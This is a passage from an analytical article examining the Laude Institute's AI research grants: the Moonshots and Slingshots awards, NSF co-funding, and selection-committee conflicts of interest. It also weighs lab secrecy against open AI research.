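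The timing also complicates Semafor's explanation. Competition over chatbots may have deepened the decline but can't have started it, because the share peaked before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise found a decline in industry-funded papers after 2020. It lists cost-cutting and the spread of online preprints as possible reasons, and notes that companies may be doing as much research as before.

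Companies have become more secretive about their best models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training time for several of their largest systems. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The average company scored 40 out of 100 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), well below the previous year's average, as Stanford (2025) reported. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to sixth in 2025, while Anthropic, the target of Konwinski's essay, rose from fifth to second.

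Academics are part of the problem too. *Position* (2026) found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the machine-learning and computer-vision conferences it studied, after several years of growth, and those figures include university papers. Konwinski's case for open research would be stronger if he asked as much of academics as he does of the labs, which he is well placed to do as a funder.

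### The case for some secrecy

Anthropic makes the opposing case. Goldman reports that the company at first judged models of Fable 5's class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. It released Fable 5 once it was confident that its safeguards would stop malicious users from exploiting those skills.

The danger is real because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to find and fix them all. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests or withdraw the model. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

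Konwinski's comparison with aviation doesn't answer this. Investigators can publish the cause of a crash because it helps engineers build safer planes and is of little use to someone who wants to bring one down. Some AI findings would help both people who want to make AI safer and people who want to do harm. Konwinski says he doesn't want "openness at all costs", so the commons would presumably withhold some findings. He doesn't explain which ones or who would choose them, and whoever did would have a smaller version of the power he objects to.

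But Anthropic's reasoning supports limits on hacking and biology much better than it supports labs hiding the size of their training datasets. The company defended the hidden limits on AI research as a way to avoid helping people who break its terms, then conceded that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told followers that the policy strengthened the claim that labs use safety to excuse monopolistic behaviour. Konwinski has a strong case here, because the labs have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and outsiders often can't tell which is behind a decision.

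## Where the money has gone, July 2025 to December 2026

By April 2026 the Laude Institute had awarded $4.1 million to 25 university teams through Moonshots. By early November it had chosen four labs for much larger awards. If each lab gets the $10 million that the teams competed for, and the Berkeley grant goes ahead as reported, the Institute has paid or promised about $59 million.

| Grant | Amount | Status |
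|---|---|---|
| Eight Moonshots seed grants of $250,000 | $2.0 million | Paid |
| Four Moonshots runner-up grants of $200,000 | $0.8 million | Paid |
| 13 Moonshots honourable mentions of $100,000 | $1.3 million | Paid |
| Moonshot lab at UC San Francisco and Berkeley | $10 million | Promised |
| Three other Moonshot labs | $30 million, if each gets the same | Promised |
| AI Systems Lab at Berkeley | $15 million | Promised, from 2027 |
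| Slingshots, at least 28 projects | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total of the known amounts | $59.1 million | $4.1 million paid |

The evidence that the $4.1 million was paid is Konwinski's statement in April that the Institute had "deployed" it. He may have been slightly early, because Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Teams Recognized in Moonshots AI Competition* still said that the teams "will receive" the smaller grants.

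The total leaves out salaries and events. It also leaves out the $1 million the Institute advertises for fixing software faults, which it would pay only if an AI system earned it.

Konwinski's own share is harder to determine because of the other donors and NSF's reported $17.25 million for Moonshots. Without the NSF money, about $42 million of the total remains. Even if Konwinski pays all of that himself, these grants will use less than half of his pledge. That excludes running costs, which could be large because the institute employs its own engineers.

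These figures come from announcements and press reports. The nonprofit's tax returns would be better evidence of what it has paid, but they may not show what Konwinski has given. Most charities can leave donors' names out of the public copy, though private foundations (charities usually funded by one main donor or family) have to include them.

### The first Moonshots round

More than 600 researchers from 47 institutions submitted 125 proposals. In its timeline, the Laude Institute also lists 120 final applications, without explaining the difference. One in five proposals won some funding, and about one in sixteen won a full seed grant.

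The Institute had not originally planned the 17 smaller grants, which more than doubled the total cost. San Miguel (2026), in *Laude Institute gives two Illinois research teams their (Moon)shots*, quotes the Institute as saying the proposals were so strong that the committee chose to fund more teams.

One seed grant supports a UCLA team, including the mathematician Terence Tao, that is building an AI system to propose new mathematics as well as prove it. Another supports a University of Chicago team that is bringing AI weather forecasts to poorer countries. The two health projects are a Stanford-led effort to simulate how mammal embryos develop and JupyterHealth, which combines medical records with readings from wearable devices.

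Carnegie Mellon is developing an AI instructor for practical jobs such as drone repair. A second Stanford team is measuring how AI is changing more than 20 kinds of work. Harvard and MIT want at least 0.5% of Americans, or about 1.7 million people, to take part in organised online deliberation within five years. Cornell is working on AI assistants and moderators for online debate, and on an independent auditor to check that they stay neutral.

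$250,000 is not a lot of money for groups like these. Many of the UCLA researchers had recently won $5 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for closely related work, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026). The Chicago team had already reached 38 million farmers with better monsoon forecasts. Konwinski says some applicants told the Institute that their proposals would not have existed without the competition. That is plausible, but applicants have an obvious reason to say this to a funder.

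The smaller grants went to projects at a similar stage. One of the two Illinois teams is designing a headset system that would let front-line health workers give more complex treatments with help from remote specialists. The Institute said all 17 of these teams would get to present their work to other philanthropic funders later in 2026.

Bak-Coleman points out that applicants in a grant competition can spend more research time applying than the grants pay for. Moonshots easily avoids this problem. If each of the 600 researchers spent a full week on a proposal, the total would be about 12 working years, and $44 million pays for far more research time than that.

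### From one lab to four

In April 2026 the Laude Institute firmly promised only one lab, the minimum in its 2025 plan. UCLA's engineering school understood that there would be a single winner.

The Institute chose four, the maximum in that plan, before its end-of-year deadline. The Center for Edge Medicine (2026), the new name for the JupyterHealth team, announced on 5 November that it was one of them, with a $10 million award over several years. The team had presented its plan at a "Demo Day" in San Francisco in October.

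The Center wants to move care out of the clinic and into daily life, so that doctors don't have to wait until patients are ill enough to come in. Its open-source software collects data from wearable devices and medical records, and its researchers will train AI models on that data to help choose treatments. They will start at UC San Francisco with patients who have connected heart, kidney and metabolic diseases, and the team has promised to show measurable improvements in care there.

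The Center did not say how many years the $10 million has to last. Over the three to five years in the Institute's original plan, it would provide $2 million to $3.3 million a year, about the size of the Berkeley grant. The Center also did not name the other three labs or state the size of their awards, so the $40 million for all four is an inference from the competition's rules.

### The National Science Foundation's money

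Four labs were chosen, but Konwinski is not necessarily paying for all four. Bak-Coleman links the $17.25 million figure to an entry in a database of NSF projects but doesn't give the award's date or terms.

He puts the cost of both Moonshots rounds at around $44 million, including the NSF money. That matches $4.1 million for the first round plus four labs at $10 million each. If all $17.25 million from the NSF goes to the labs, taxpayers are covering about 43% of their cost, and the Institute and its private donors must provide the other $23 million or so. The NSF money may well explain why there are four labs instead of the one promised, since it would pay for most of two.

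The NSF award fits poorly with the 2024 paper's call for rich technologists to pay instead of the government, but it is consistent with Patterson's April 2026 statement that the Institute was not set up in opposition to federal funding. Still, the award makes Moonshots a weaker example of private money filling a gap the government had left.

It also raises the question of who chooses the labs. NSF ran the competition when it shared the cost of its AI institutes with Capital One and Intel, whereas in Moonshots a private institute set up the committee, and its main donor sits on it. NSF may have reviewed the labs' proposals itself before paying, in which case this matters much less.

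Bak-Coleman sees the award as part of the Trump administration's push for "innovative models for funding and sharing research". The administration may have liked Moonshots for that reason, but Konwinski and Patterson didn't design it to fit the policy. They opened the competition in June 2025, and the White House document Bak-Coleman cites is from July 2026.

He also writes that Moonshots nearly outspends NSF, which he says spent "just $95 million this year". NSF's whole budget is billions of dollars, and the article he links to is about cuts to social science, so he presumably means NSF's spending on that field. But $17.25 million is still less than a fifth of that, and much of Moonshots is not social science.

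### Judges among the winners

Bak-Coleman's most serious complaint is that "committee members are welcome to win". He looked at the academics on the selection committee, left out those he thought unlikely to apply, and found that eight of the other 13 were on funded teams. One of them, James Zou of Stanford, was on two.

The Laude Institute's results confirm five of the eight names, all on $250,000 teams: Michiel Bakker, Erik Brynjolfsson, David Rand, Diyi Yang and Zou. The universities and project titles of the runners-up also fit his claims that Gillian Hadfield was on the Johns Hopkins team and Zou was on a second Stanford team. He places Yejin Choi and Chris Bail on teams that got honourable mentions.

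His choice of 13 helps his case a little, because he lists 16 academics on the committee, and eight out of 16 is 50%, not 62%. But the pattern is striking with either number. Committee members were on four of the eight top teams and two of the four runners-up, but on at most two of the 13 teams with honourable mentions. Their teams won at least $1.5 million of the $4.1 million. If all 13 academics applied, roughly 60% of their teams got money, compared with about 16% of other teams.

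This doesn't prove favouritism. The Institute wanted judges who were leaders in these four areas, and such people win a lot of grants wherever they apply. Computer science conferences routinely let reviewers submit papers, as long as they stay out of decisions about their own, so the arrangement may have seemed normal to everyone involved. NSF is stricter and generally keeps people off a panel if they have a proposal in the same competition.

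The Institute may have followed the conference model. It asked for short abstracts a month before the final deadline, partly to "finalize review assignments", so it apparently assigned each proposal to particular reviewers. It could have kept members from reviewing their own teams' proposals.

Patterson wrote that the committee passed over Nobel and Turing laureates when a less famous team had a more promising idea. That is a good answer to the concern that the committee favoured fame, but it doesn't show whether the committee favoured its own members, which is the concern Bak-Coleman's figures raise.

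The Institute could publish its recusal rules and the number of committee members who applied and were rejected. If a dozen more of their proposals failed, Bak-Coleman's figures would look much less damning.

The same question applies to the labs, where each award is worth forty times a seed grant. UCLA Samueli reported in April that the eight finalists would present their work to the selection committee. None of the eight researchers who lead the Center for Edge Medicine is on that committee.

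Bak-Coleman also complains that the topics suit the technology industry, and points out that Anthropic is putting $200 million into research in the same area as the Moonshots work on retraining. The list of winners seems to weaken this complaint. The Stanford team in that area plans randomised trials, which could show that AI tools help workers less than the companies hope, and another winning project, on weather forecasts for Indian farmers, has little to do with selling chatbots.

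### Slingshots and the Institute's own engineers

Much less is public about the cost of Slingshots. Heath wrote in June 2026 that 15 teams had received these grants, but that number matches the first batch alone. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for AI developers, reports that the Institute announced a third batch of 13 projects in 2026. The first and third batches bring the total to at least 28 projects, and perhaps about 40 if the second batch was a similar size.

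If the average project cost as much as a Moonshots seed grant, 40 projects would cost $10 million. The real figure could be quite different, because the Institute also gives these teams computing power, help with infrastructure and advice on turning research into a product.

The Laude Institute's first batch of projects, listed in *slingshots one*, includes software for running language models quickly, a Carnegie Mellon project to make coding agents small enough to run on a laptop, and a benchmark from Stanford and Princeton in which AI systems compete by maintaining and improving a codebase over many rounds.

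Two of the Berkeley projects involve the four people Konwinski named as leaders of the future AI Systems Lab. Ion Stoica, Matei Zaharia and Joey Gonzalez are on one, a system for training AI agents by trial and error. Stoica and Raluca-Ada Popa are on another with a similar aim. The group that received his first large grant therefore also got help from his first batch of small ones. They are obvious people to fund in this field, but Konwinski could have found them without a new institute.

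Some of the money pays the Institute's own staff. They work on Harbor, which grew out of Terminal-Bench and lets developers test their AI agents on many benchmarks, dozens by March 2026, with one set of tools. The engineers have also built "Impact Profiles", public pages that describe what a researcher has created and what other people have done with it. Grant totals don't include this work, though it is part of the hands-on help that Konwinski promised at the launch.

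### The Wisconsin gift

The University of Wisconsin–Madison raised $100 million in gift commitments, separate from Konwinski's pledge, for its new College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence, which was due to open on 1 July 2026. The university's *University Of Wisconsin Receives $100 Million For Its New AI College* lists Konwinski among the donors, along with John Morgridge, a former chief executive of Cisco, and his wife Tashia; Scott Cook, a co-founder of the software company Intuit; and Epic, a software company based near the university.

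The $100 million Wisconsin gift is for the college, not the Laude Institute, and the university does not break down the total by donor. Adding the full gift to Konwinski's $100 million pledge would credit him with $200 million, though his share of the gift could be small.
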